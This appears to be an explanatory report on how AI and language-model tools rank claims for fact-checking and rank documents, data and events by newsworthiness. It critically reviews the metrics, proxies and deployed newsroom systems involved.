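|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyben and colleagues: formal texts and social media posts, half of them check-worthy | 16 | 0.92 | 0.79 (Nemotron-4 340B, of 15 tested) | Accuracy |
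| Amatya and colleagues: 2,740 sentences from the 2016 US presidential debates | English | 0.79 | 0.84 (GPT-5.2) | Weighted F1 |
| Amatya and colleagues: 317 sentences from the 2024 CheckThat! competition | English | 0.75 | 0.86 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Weighted F1 |
| *When Hate Meets Facts*: 1,615 claims from forum messages | English | Not tested | 0.59 (OLMo2-32B, of 12 tested) | Agreement with one expert |

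Fine-tuned models clearly outperformed general models in Hyben and colleagues' study but did worse than them in Amatya and colleagues' study. The age of the general models probably explains part of the difference. Hyben and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave them no examples. Amatya and colleagues used newer models and gave them six examples. The wording of the prompt also matters a lot. When Hyben and colleagues replaced a simple prompt with one that went through the criteria step by step, Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 59% to 75%, but GPT-4.1 fell from 73% to 65%. Buyers therefore can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with its replacement.

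The weighted F1 scores in Amatya and colleagues' study make the models look better at finding check-worthy sentences than they are. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for check-worthy sentences and the F1 for all other sentences, weighting each by the number of sentences in that group. Because 73.5% of the debate sentences aren't check-worthy, a tool that flagged nothing would score 0.62. On the check-worthy sentences alone, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.69 and the fine-tuned model about 0.50.

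In *When Hate Meets Facts*, the best model had a kappa of 0.37 with the expert on the three classes, while pairs of human experts had kappas from 0.49 to 0.63. When the researchers merged the two classes of sentences not worth checking, the model's kappa rose to 0.48, which means much of the disagreement was over whether an unimportant sentence was a claim. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The study left out commercial models, such as those Amatya and colleagues tested, because other researchers might not be able to reproduce the results.

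For English, a recent general model with written criteria is the best scorer for a team that can afford it. None of the three studies tested a model as recent as GPT-5.2 in any other language. Hyben and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on four languages absent from the training data (Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch), and accuracy fell from 92% to between 81% and 87%.

### What a missing fact-check means

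All three approaches need labelled sentences, at least for testing. Developers can take these labels from past fact-checks by marking every claim that fact-checkers covered as check-worthy and everything else as not, as in the early CheckThat! datasets. Some of these labels may be wrong, because a claim that nobody checked may still have been worth checking.

Suppose a speech has 1,000 sentences, 100 of them deserve a check, and the fact-checkers have time for 20. If the checked sentences are labeled positive and the rest negative, 80 of the 980 negative labels are wrong. A tool that found exactly the right 100 sentences would have a measured precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33, while a tool that found only the 20 would score 1.00 on both. Training on these labels causes a similar problem, because it trains the software to reject 80 sentences that closely resemble the 20 it trains the software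 to accept.

One remedy is to have people label every sentence, as ClaimBuster's makers did, so that the labels don't depend on a team's workload. Another is to treat unchecked claims as unknown, as Dustin Wright and Isabelle Augenstein proposed in 2020. They used positive-unlabelled learning, a set of methods for data where some items are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative.

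A third solution is to take the examples that are not check-worthy from a different source. MultiCW counts claims from fact-checking articles as check-worthy by definition. It had no formal texts that were not check-worthy, so it used sentences from Wikipedia, on the grounds that they are common knowledge. But a model can do well on such data by learning to recognise an encyclopedia's style. The fine-tuned models were 97% accurate on formal texts and 87% accurate on informal ones.

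The informal texts have a similar weakness. In 11 of the 16 languages, the source datasets had no informal texts that were not check-worthy, so Hyben and colleagues machine-translated English ones. German, French and Portuguese are among the 11, and their check-worthy posts were all original, so a model could separate the two groups partly by spotting translated text. The fine-tuned models did best in these three languages, at 96% to 98%. They did worst in Arabic, at 80% to 81%, where the source data had plenty of original posts of both kinds. Hyben and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how languages express claims. Both explanations fit the scores, so a newsroom should not expect 92% on its own material.

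### Calibration

Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims scored at 0.8 deserve a check. Language models' scores are often poorly calibrated. In Amatya and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 4B, a small model that costs little to run, flagged 66% of the debate sentences when only 26.5% deserved a check. It found 90% of the check-worthy sentences, but only 36% of the sentences it flagged were check-worthy.

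Amatya and colleagues correct such scores without retraining the model. They keep a set of sentences that people have labelled 1 (check-worthy) or 0 (not), and have the model score those too. For each new sentence, the software finds the labelled sentences closest in meaning, works out how far the model's scores for them were from the labels, and adds the average error to the new score:

corrected score = model's score + average of (label − model's score) over the nearest labelled sentences

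Suppose the model gives a new sentence a score of 0.8. It gave the three nearest labelled sentences 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and people had labelled them 0, 0 and 1. The errors, label minus score, are −0.9, −0.7 and +0.2, which average −0.47, so the corrected score is 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software would no longer flag the sentence.

This table gives weighted F1 before and after correction with the ten nearest sentences.

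| Model | Debates, before | Debates, after | CheckThat! 2024, before | CheckThat! 2024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned model in commercial use | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, called practically every sentence check-worthy, so its scores carried almost no information. Averaging the human labels of the ten nearest sentences, without using the model, gave 0.70 on the debates and 0.81 on the CheckThat! data. Nearly all of the model's corrected performance therefore came from the human labels. The method needs a fair number of them; Amatya and colleagues used 1,314 for the debates and 2,406 for the CheckThat! data.

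The correction fails when nearby sentences are poor guides. Gemma 3 4B gave "I have no loans from Russia" a score of 0.30, which was too low for a claim that deserved a check, and the correction lowered it further to −0.33. "But the Middle East still controls a lot of the prices" had a correct score of 0.70, which the correction lowered to −0.03. Corrected scores can fall outside the 0 to 1 range, so they can't be read as probabilities. The method also gives each score a margin of error that should contain the true label 95% of the time. On the debates, it did so about 65% of the time with three neighbours and 47% with ten.

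Calibration matters most for tools with a cut-off. Simpler methods adjust all scores by one rule, such as lowering every score that is too high. That changes how many claims pass the cut-off but not their order, so a fact-checker who reads from the top sees the same list. Amatya and colleagues' correction differs from sentence to sentence, so it can change the order. But they measured only yes-or-no decisions, and it is still unknown whether the correction improves the top of the list.

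### Why tools rank claims

Suppose a tool reads 300,000 sentences a day, and 300 of them deserve checking. It finds 90% of those 300 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Deserving sentences flagged: 0.90 × 300 = 270
- Other sentences flagged: 0.01 × 299,700 = 2,997
- Total flagged: 3,267, of which 270, or about 8%, are right

Reading the flagged sentences at ten seconds each would take about nine hours. For half of them to be check-worthy at the same recall, the tool could wrongly flag only 270 of the 299,700 sentences that aren't, or 0.09%. A tool with an error rate of 8% on both kinds of sentence would do worse, flagging 24,252 sentences, of which about 1% would be check-worthy. That error rate is roughly what 92% accuracy means on a test like MultiCW, where half the texts are check-worthy.

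This is why developers rank claims instead of giving each one a yes or no. In the example, the tool answers yes for 3,267 sentences, although its confidence was probably much higher for some than for others. A ranked list keeps that information, so each team can read as far down as its size allows, and nobody has to choose one cut-off for everyone.

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* describes a prototype that at first hid every claim that a classifier rejected. A later version showed all claims in order of probability so that users could adjust the ranking. If each of the four classifiers correctly passed 75% of the claims that met its criterion, and their errors were unrelated, the original design would have shown only 32% of the claims that met all four criteria.

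Claims can be ranked only if their scores differ. When a general language model writes its own scores, it tends to produce round numbers, and Amatya and colleagues warn that these scores can bunch together until they carry no information. If 500 claims all score 0.8, their order is arbitrary. The prototype's designers avoided this by using the probability the model assigned to its answer as the score. At the time, they could get these probabilities only from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

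### Combining several scores

A tool that scores several factors has to combine them into one number before it can rank. In the prototype, users set a weight from 0 to 1 for each factor with a slider. If w is the weight and p is the probability that the claim meets the criterion, the simplest formula is the linear one:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The designers wanted the ranking to respond more strongly when users moved a slider, so they squared each term:

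S = w₁²p₁² + w₂²p₂² + … + wₙ²pₙ²

In the linear formula, moving a slider changes the score at a constant rate of p. In the squared formula the rate is 2wp², which is greater than p only when w is more than 1/(2p). The squared formula is therefore more responsive at weights above 0.56 for a claim with a probability of 0.9, but never for a claim with a probability of 0.5 or less. The designers acknowledge the drawback that users' weights have very little effect on claims classified as failing the criterion.

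Squaring also changes which claims come first, even if the user leaves every weight at 1. Take three invented claims and two factors:

| Claim | Verifiable | Harmful | Linear score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 + 1.00 = 1.00 |

The linear formula ranks the claims B, A, C. The squared formula ranks them C, A, B, because squaring gives one very high score more weight than two moderate ones. Claim C could be a prediction that nobody can check, so a developer who squares the scores has even more need of a minimum checkability score, set low enough that an unreliable classifier doesn't remove good claims. It also makes sense to show users the separate scores, since fact-checkers can't tell from the total alone why C ranks first.

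### Tools in use

Full Fact's ranking system works in two stages, according to News Machines, which dates the system's launch to May 2025. First, it uses keyword lists to pick out sentences on topics such as energy policy, asylum seekers and health. Then a generative model scores each sentence on whether it affects many people or just one, whether it is specific and measurable, and whether it is a personal experience or a prediction. The keyword stage costs little to run and leaves far fewer sentences for the expensive model to process. But claims never reach the model if their subject is missing from the lists or if they use new slang for a listed subject.

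Full Fact describes a classifier, trained on 10,000 labelled articles, that sorts news into 17 topics as an alternative to keywords. For long videos, the charity has experimented with using a generative model to find passages that make specific health claims, give specific advice or use emotive language. The software ranks the passages, and the fact-checker watches only those parts. The software found the section of a two-hour podcast that contained serious misinformation about vaccines.

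The tools can also score claims for potential harm. Nyariki reports that this score follows Cunliffe-Jones's model, so it depends partly on how wrong a claim is. This seems to conflict with Full Fact's rule against asking a model whether a claim is true. If nobody has checked a claim, its score is best treated as a guess about the harm it would do if it were false.

Over 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, according to its tool page, but its annual review counts 29 organisations in 14 countries during 2025. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the charity also offered American newsrooms subsidised licences for the tools.

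Dubawa's audio tool, introduced in 2024, follows the same early steps for West African radio. It records programmes on a schedule, transcribes them, extracts claims and gives them to human fact-checkers. The developers recorded 390 hours of four programmes in Nigeria and Ghana, then fine-tuned Ada, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Okewunmi and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model had a precision of 88% and a recall of 87%. The two other models the developers tried had a precision of about 40%.

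Those figures are weak evidence of how well the model works on radio. Of the 8,226 sentences in the combined dataset, 7,976 came from ClaimBuster's presidential debates. Only 250 came from radio, and all 250 were claims. The model therefore had no examples of radio talk without claims, such as greetings, jokes or callers' stories, which is most of what it has to reject. Taddy told GIJN that the tool sometimes misses context or highlights claims that don't need checking, but she still found it valuable. Dubawa also has a chatbot that gives users verdicts on claims rather than choosing what to check.

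European fact-checkers are extending claim matching from single claims to recurring stories that cross borders. In 2025, Full Fact and the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita started Prebunking at Scale with more than 40 fact-checking organisations. Its software monitors short videos and other social media for early signs of a false narrative, so that fact-checkers can warn people before it spreads. According to News Machines, the software identifies a harmful narrative in one country, reduces it to a pattern such as "the government caused this disaster", and predicts the versions likely to appear elsewhere after a similar event. If false claims about floods spread in Spain, for example, fact-checkers in Germany could prepare before the next heavy rain.

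This is harder than matching two sentences. Claims about different floods depend on different facts, so a fact-check of one can't settle the other. The fact-checker knows in advance what to look for but still has to research the local facts. The first version supports five languages, and the target date for supporting about 20 has moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

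## Ranking documents, data and events by newsworthiness

Tools that rank court filings or spreadsheets have less to learn from than tools that rank claims, which can learn from the claims that fact-checkers chose. Nobody can measure newsworthiness directly, and editors never saw most of the items, so developers pick a proxy label, such as the page where an editor put a story, whether a newspaper covered a subject, the number of people talking about an event, or ratings from lay people. Each proxy also measures something other than news value, and the tool learns that too.

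### Front pages

Newspaper editors rank the news every day when they decide what goes on the front page. Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora*, trained language models to predict that decision, using weekday New York Times articles from 1987 to 2001, half from the front page and half from the rest of the paper. They tested the models on about 221,000 later articles, of which about 5% had run on the front page.

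The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen front-page article higher than a randomly chosen article from elsewhere in the paper. The curve plots the share of front-page articles the model correctly identifies against the share of other articles it wrongly labels as front-page, at every cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best model reached 0.93, and a simple classifier that used only words and short phrases reached 0.85.

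A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful list. Suppose 10 documents out of 1,000 deserve a story, and a tool puts them at positions 71 to 80. Each of the 10 ranks above 920 of the 990 other documents, so the AUC is 920 ÷ 990, or 0.93, but a reporter who reads only the first 70 documents would find none of them.

The researchers wanted to find leads in government records, so they ran the models on documents that no editor had placed in a newspaper. A journalist who had worked at a major national newspaper and been present when it laid out its pages read 100 documents from each collection and marked those that justified sending a reporter. The table gives the result of the best model for each collection.

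| Collection | AUC |
|---|---|
| State bills, 2010–2018 | 0.88 |
| Los Angeles City Council agenda items, 2015–2019 | 0.79 |
| Appeals court opinions, 2008–2018 | 0.70 |

The paper's summary gives only the 0.88, which a buyer could easily mistake for the result on all three. Each figure also depends on one person's opinion of 100 documents.

The words the models weighted most heavily help explain the drop. In front-page articles, one model gave most weight to "threatens", "startling" and "stunned". In other articles it gave most weight to words such as "Suffolk", "Connecticut" and "Knicks", which belong to the local and sports sections. The model had partly learned to tell the Times's sections apart, and city council business is all local. When the researchers gave the best model only the events in each article, its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.76. So part of its performance depended on how reporters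 wrote the stories, and a bill has no opening paragraph explaining why it matters.

The training data also contained only articles the Times had published, so the models learned to separate big news from smaller news. The data had no examples of the routine business that a reporter reading council minutes has to filter out.

### Homepages

A modest story can reach the front page on a quiet day and miss it on a busy one. Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *NewsHomepages* by comparing stories that shared a page at the same moment. They collected 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news homepages and used software to find the box that each article occupied. They then trained a separate model for each of 31 outlets to predict, from the text of two neighbouring articles, which one the editors had given more space or placed higher up or further left.

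On the New York Times homepage, the best model had an F1 of 0.93 when it predicted size alone and 0.75 when it predicted size and position together. The 0.93 probably overstates the model's skill, because large items usually carry a longer headline or a summary. The model read the text as it appeared on the page, so it could often pick the larger item by its length. For other outlets, F1 ranged from 0.81 for the Daily Climate to 0.23 for Breitbart and 0.18 for the technology site Ars Technica.

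Welsh and colleagues then had the models rank policies from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The Weather Channel's model favoured items such as reducing pollution from wastewater, the Wall Street Journal's favoured bond sales and contract changes, and the model for the left-leaning magazine Mother Jones favoured protection for the city's sanctuary policy. A newsroom that adopts such a model also adopts another outlet's preferences. When the researchers showed the results to a group of journalists, 81% said they were impressed and would consider using such a system. Their interest can't show whether the models had found the right policies because, as Welsh and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how an outlet's editors would have ranked the same list.

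### Past coverage

The San Francisco policies came from an earlier study, *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues, 2023), which used a more direct proxy for newsworthiness, whether the local newspaper wrote about a proposal. The researchers collected 13,089 proposals that the Board of Supervisors discussed between 2013 and 2023, and 202,644 articles from the San Francisco Chronicle.

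Nobody had recorded which article covered which proposal, so the researchers built the labels with software. It narrowed the articles to those about the board, then to those about votes and policy, then to those about recent votes, and matched the remaining articles to proposals by their wording. The F1 for these links was 0.68, compared with 0.16 for matching by wording alone. The labels are therefore imperfect, and a proposal would be marked as not covered if the article about it used completely different words. By these labels, the Chronicle covered 1,105 proposals, or about 8%.

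The researchers trained a small version of GPT-3 on proposals from before 2021 and tested it on later ones. Its input was the proposal, the number of earlier meetings and articles about it, and extracts from the board's discussion and the public's comments. Its F1 was 0.25 on the real mix of 180 covered and 2,310 uncovered proposals. Without the discussion and comments, which a reporter doesn't have before the meeting, its F1 was 0.16.

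The study's better-known figure is an F1 of 0.59, close to the 0.63 that two experienced journalists achieved on the same test. The test sample had one covered proposal for every two uncovered ones, so flagging every proposal would score 0.50, compared with 0.13 on the real mix of proposals. The journalists also came from newspapers outside San Francisco, so they hadn't seen the years of local coverage that the model drew on.

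In a second test, the journalists compared the model's top ten proposals from a meeting with ten chosen at random, and preferred the model's list 84% of the time. A random list is easy to beat, though, because the Chronicle covered only one to three of the 50 to 60 proposals at a typical meeting. If it covered two out of 55, ten random picks would miss both about two-thirds of the time. Almost any rule that removed routine business would do better. The words "grant", "contract" and "authorizing" were much less common in covered proposals, so filtering out proposals that contain a few such words might also work well. A harder test would compare the model's list with the ten proposals that the board discussed longest, or with a local reporter's own choices.

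The recall figures better show what the model adds. Its ten highest-ranked proposals at each meeting included 64% of those that the Chronicle covered. A simple word-based classifier reached 51%, and GPT-4, without training on the Chronicle's coverage, reached 41%. GPT-4 recognised national subjects such as the response to COVID-19 but missed local ones, including a ban on scooters and the renaming of a street.

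Coverage also reflects what a newspaper had the staff and inclination to notice. "Lawsuit" and "settlement" were among the words that marked a proposal as unlikely to get coverage, yet a settlement can reveal how a city treated someone. Journalists told the researchers that councils sometimes put important policies in parts of the agenda that pass with little discussion. Covered proposals got 7.7 minutes of discussion on average and the others 2.1, so a model that learned from meetings would tend to rank a deliberately buried item low. It would also struggle with the first event of its kind. The models most often got COVID-19 stories wrong.

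### Bursts of attention

*Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes a system at the news agency Reuters that used public attention as one signal of newsworthiness. The software processed more than 12 million tweets a day, about 2% of Twitter's traffic. It discarded spam and chatter, and treated any three tweets with similar content as a possible event.

Tracer's newsworthiness score for a cluster of tweets combined how closely the tweets resembled subjects in a year of posts by 31 news accounts, whether they named people, organisations or places that often appear in the news, and how large the cluster was. The size score was log(number of tweets) ÷ log(500), with a maximum of 1, so 3 tweets score 0.18, 50 score 0.63 and 500 score 1. The first few dozen tweets therefore raise the size score much more than later ones.

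Reuters journalists advised the developers to use three grades:

- Newsworthy events have significant impact and global interest, so a major agency could report them.
- Partially newsworthy events have local impact and suit local media.
- The rest are not newsworthy.

Two annotators graded 400 clusters with a weighted kappa of 0.68, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They placed 11% in the top grade and 31% in the middle one. Tracer had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.59 for the top grade. These fell to 0.58 and 0.52 before any news agency had reported the event, when an early warning is most useful.

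Tracer still gave Reuters a lead of 8 to 60 minutes on more than 50 major stories, and it found events matching about 70% of the headlines that Reuters, the Associated Press and CNN published in one week. Selection was harder. In a week in August 2017, Tracer marked an average of 6,695 clusters a day as potentially newsworthy, while Reuters published about 255 stories a day. Liu and colleagues also point out that an explosion in New York is bigger news than one in a war zone. The two may look the same in the data, and tweet counts or lists of subjects can't settle which is more newsworthy.

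### Newness

The New York Times's search agent for the Jeffrey Epstein documents uses a different proxy. When a reporter enters a name, the agent searches the files, the newspaper's own archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein. It treats whatever is in the files but missing from the other two as new. According to *Epstein Files Engine*, more than 100 journalists asked the agent 4,500 questions between February and mid-June 2026. About 60 of the resulting reports focused on particular targets, and at least 20 of those contributed to published articles. Most leads failed the newspaper's checks, often because they involved living people and unproven allegations.

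Before it can find new material, the agent has to recognise pages that the government had released before. It compares two pages by the meaning of their text and by a small fingerprint of how they look:

similarity = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) ÷ 3

The software treats two pages as duplicates when their combined similarity score is 0.92 or more. Two copies of the same printed form with different names on them might have a visual similarity of 0.97 and a text similarity of 0.80, for a combined score of 0.923. The software would then treat the second form as a repeat of the first.

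The newspaper's developers checked a sample by hand and estimated that the software catches 86% of true duplicates, but that only 28% of the pages it flags are duplicates. It flagged about 630,000 of 2.68 million pages, which implies about 450,000 false alarms. In a sample query that the developers published, the agent excludes flagged pages when it looks for new material. The developers argue that many false alarms are useful, such as versions of one page with different redactions. But reporters want to see a page that reveals a previously redacted name, so a newsroom that copies this method should let them see the flagged pages too.

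### Written criteria

A developer can ask editors to write down what they value rather than infer it from what they published. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, tried this at the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Senior editors defined four criteria, and the researchers turned these into detailed prompts for eight language models. The models and 27 editors then gave the same 30 articles a score of up to 5 on each criterion.

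The researchers measured agreement among the editors with an intraclass correlation. They chose a version that estimates the reliability of the editors' average score, which can be high when there are many editors, even if they disagree a great deal. If R is the reliability of an average of k editors, the reliability of a single editor is R ÷ (k − (k − 1) × R). The last column applies this formula, assuming that each average covered 20 editors. The true number is uncertain because many editors left articles unrated and the researchers excluded some of them.

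| Criterion | What earns a high score | Average of all editors | One editor, if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Expert analysis based on facts | 0.942 | 0.45 |
| Cross-border relevance | A universal side that matters to other Europeans | 0.891 | 0.29 |
| Diversity | New voices from under-reported communities | 0.791 | 0.16 |
| Forward-looking | Innovative, constructive approaches to common problems | 0.747 | 0.13 |

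Some editors were also much stricter than others. On diversity, one editor averaged 0.18 and another 3.2. A tool's scores can therefore match the panel's average and still differ from those of the editor on duty.

Mel and Noir report that the two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, had a 75% overlap with the editors' top five articles, but the lists they print share four articles out of five, which is 80%. The other six models shared two or three. All eight clearly did better than picking five of the 30 articles at random, which would match about one on average. However, replacing one article in a list of five changes the overlap by 20 percentage points, and 30 articles are too few to show that Qwen is better than GPT-4o, which shared three. All eight models are now old.

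Editors can read written criteria, argue about them and change them. The criteria can't reward anything that nobody wrote down, though, and none of these four covers whether a story is new or how many people it affects. That suits the project, which chooses published articles to share between countries, but it would be a poor way to find breaking news. Listing the right values isn't enough either. In the week-long field test in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, the prompt mentioned impact, but the model still overrated vague novelty and underrated concrete effects.

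### Leads from datasets

A dataset has no headline or wording to score, so a tool must first produce findings and then rank them. *Using Generative Agents to Create Tip Sheets for Investigative Data Reporting* (Veerbeek, 2024) describes a system that Veerbeek developed with Nicholas Diakopoulos, which gives GPT-4 three roles. The "reporter" looks at the data and writes ten questions. For each question, the "analyst" plans an analysis, revises the plan after comments from the "editor", and runs the code. The reporter then decides whether the result is newsworthy, worth another attempt or a dead end. The editor checks the newsworthy results, and the reporter condenses those that remain into a tip sheet of ten findings.

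The researchers tested the system on data behind five published investigations, all nominated for data journalism awards. The subjects included Los Angeles's scoring system for homeless people and extrajudicial killings in Bangladesh. They ran the system three times on each dataset and did the same with a simpler version that answered each question in one step. This produced 300 tips, which they judged without knowing which version had written them:

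- A tip was valid if it was a reasonable inference from the data, which the researchers checked by hand.
- It matched the published story if it described the same relationship, ranking or number as a claim in the article, even if the wording or method differed.
- It was potentially newsworthy if it fitted at least one of eight news values, such as surprise, magnitude, controversy or bad news.

| | Valid | Matched the story | Potentially newsworthy |
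|---|---|---|---|
| Three roles | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Simpler version | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

About one in nine tips from the better version was wrong, so a reporter has to repeat the analysis before using any of them. The newsworthiness test was lenient, since a large number alone could satisfy "magnitude". The match with the story ranged from 0.13 for the homelessness data to 0.57 for the killings in Bangladesh. A low match is less worrying, because the original reporters may have left out good findings for lack of space.

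The data on Spain's emergency contracts during the pandemic contained errors that mattered little in overall totals but produced false findings when the three-role system examined how the variables interacted. The analyst sometimes noted that the data might be wrong, but these notes never reached the final tip sheet. A newsroom building a similar system could require every tip to include its caveats.

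Veerbeek measured how many tips matched the published stories but not how many of the stories' findings the system missed. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure of coverage for a newer system, which turns a dataset into a finished web article. Across 18 datasets, the system's articles covered an average of 50.4% of the claims in articles that people had published from the same data, and the human articles covered an average of 35.1% of the system's claims.

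The true rate of independent discovery is probably lower, because the system could search the web and its article cited the human one in 14 of the 18 cases. Two claims also counted as a match if a language model judged that they covered the same topic, a looser standard than Veerbeek's. The system did best on short pieces from The Economist, covering 73% of their claims, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the pieces' narrow, predictable subjects. They conclude that people are still clearly better at choosing the angle. Their judges were readers, and they left tests with journalists for later.

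Newsrooms have been more cautious about letting software choose the story. *DataWeave* (Yousuf, Laxman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed with The Chronicle of Higher Education for exploring federal data about American colleges. Early prototypes ran analyses on their own, but they assumed columns that didn't exist, misread tables and produced misleading totals without warning. Journalists could easily spot these mistakes once they saw the intermediate steps. The current tool therefore asks journalists to clarify ambiguous questions, shows the database query it ran, and leaves them to decide what is interesting. In the deployment logs, 18 people used it in 298 sessions, and two thirds of the moves from one step to the next refined an earlier question. One person accounted for 105 of the sessions, so the totals are weak evidence of how widely the newsroom depends on the tool.

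Investigative journalists interviewed for *This could save us months of work* (2025) were similarly divided. One mentioned using language models to generate first leads from leaked material, while another doubted that the models could "interpret data in the way that humans do".

CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, runs a database called Digital Democracy that records hearings, votes, bills and donations in the state legislature. Its *About Digital Democracy* describes an AI tool that scans the database for story ideas. According to Newspack's *How CalMatters drove subscriber and donation growth with their new newsletter*, the tool looks for patterns called "phenomena", such as a legislator who speaks for far longer than usual, a bill whose text changes completely at the last minute, or a vote that breaks with a legislator's record. The tool uses departure from the norm as a proxy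 for newsworthiness, which has the advantage that a reporter can see at once why an item is on the list.

CalMatters (2026) offers the tip sheets free to participating newsrooms. It has trained journalists in more than 20 of them, according to its Online News Association awards entry, and a version of the database now covers Hawaii. People still choose which tips to follow because the patterns "don't take news value into account as much as we'd like", chief executive Neil Chase told Newspack. For example, legislators can kill a bill quietly by abstaining, according to the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics*, but only a reporter with sources can find out whether a particular missed vote was deliberate.

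The tip sheets also contributed to an investigation with CBS News into how California's legislature systematically avoids accountability. Because nearly every legislator follows this practice, alerts about unusual behaviour could only have been a starting point.

### What each proxy rewards

| Proxy | What it rewards | A good story it would rank low |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page placement | National subjects, urgency and dramatic wording | A dry inspection report on an unsafe bridge in a small county |
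| Homepage size and position | The taste of one outlet | A school funding scandal, if the model comes from a technology site |
| Past coverage | Subjects the local paper already follows | A legal settlement that a council approves without discussion |
| Bursts of attention | Public events that many people see and post about | Slow water contamination in a town where few people post |
| Newness | Names and facts missing from earlier coverage | A fact reported years ago that matters now because the person is running for office |
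| Written criteria | Qualities that editors thought to list | A two-paragraph report of a minister's resignation, under the four European criteria |
| Departure from the norm | Unusual votes, sums or speeches | A harmful practice that everyone follows |
| Findings computed from one dataset | Totals, rankings and differences between groups | A case where officials left the damaging records out of the data |

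The first four proxies share a weakness: they all depend on attention that journalists or the public have already given. Combining them would increase a tool's certainty about familiar subjects but do little to find stories that everyone has neglected. To find those, a newsroom needs at least one signal that doesn't depend on past attention, such as a written criterion for under-reported communities or an alert for unusual spending.

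## Checking claims automatically instead of ranking them

Fact-checkers rank claims because they can't check them all. According to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the world's more than 400 fact-checking organisations together complete only about 110,000 checks a year, or roughly 300 a day. Software can now search the web for evidence and reach a verdict in minutes. If a newsroom can check every claim, it may seem to have no reason to choose among them.

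Full Fact interviewed fact-checking professionals from 24 organisations for a 2020 report. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) reports that most of them did not believe anyone would use tools that reach verdicts in the foreseeable future. They wanted help with finding claims and evidence.

### From a claim to a verdict

Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, describe a system that shows its work at every step:

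1. Question. A language model writes ten yes-or-no questions about the claim, five on the assumption that it is true and five on the assumption that it is false. One claim was that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying COVID-related federal unemployment benefits. A question from the second group asks whether any state started later.
2. Search. The software collects the top ten web pages for each question. It skips fact-checkers' own sites, sites that fact-checkers consider unreliable, and anything published after the claim.
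3. Answer. It summarises the pages, and a model uses only those summaries to answer each question with yes, no or unverified.
4. Judge. A small classifier counts the answers and picks one of six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", the lowest rating on PolitiFact's scale.
5. Write. A model writes an article that explains the verdict, and the software condenses it.

The system took 15 to 16 minutes per claim on an ordinary laptop. It scored 80% on political claims, but Altoe and colleagues count a neighbouring rating as correct, such as "true" for a claim that fact-checkers rated "mostly true". On the system's training data, a program that answered "half true" every time would score 61% by this measure. On claims from three fact-checking organisations, the final version scored 70% after the researchers removed claims about images and claims that nobody could verify. They argue that an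 earlier filter should remove such claims, so their checker still depends on the first steps of triage.

Checks are also becoming cheaper to run. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) used a small language model with live web search and reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a public collection of real claims with verdicts. This was better than earlier systems that used much larger models, including GPT-4o. The quality of the evidence seems to matter more than the size of the model. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models struggled, but curated evidence helped. Newer models have since replaced those 15.

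### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

Old claims are easier to check than new ones, because journalists have had time to write about them. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested their system, RealTiCheck, on claims from the previous 24 hours. The system searches the web for related news, uses language models for narrow tasks, and then combines what it has found to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

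On existing test datasets, RealTiCheck had a macro-F1 of 0.81, which is the unweighted average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for the rest. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved the score by 5.9%, keeping only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. But a claim about a small town may have been covered only by a local site, which the mainstream filter would exclude, and this problem may not show up in these datasets.

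The researchers also compared ways of combining conflicting evidence. A majority vote often did worse than a threshold rule, which labels a claim supported only if a set share of the evidence supports it. If three out of eight articles support a claim, the system would label it supported at a threshold of 25%, but not at 75% or by majority vote.

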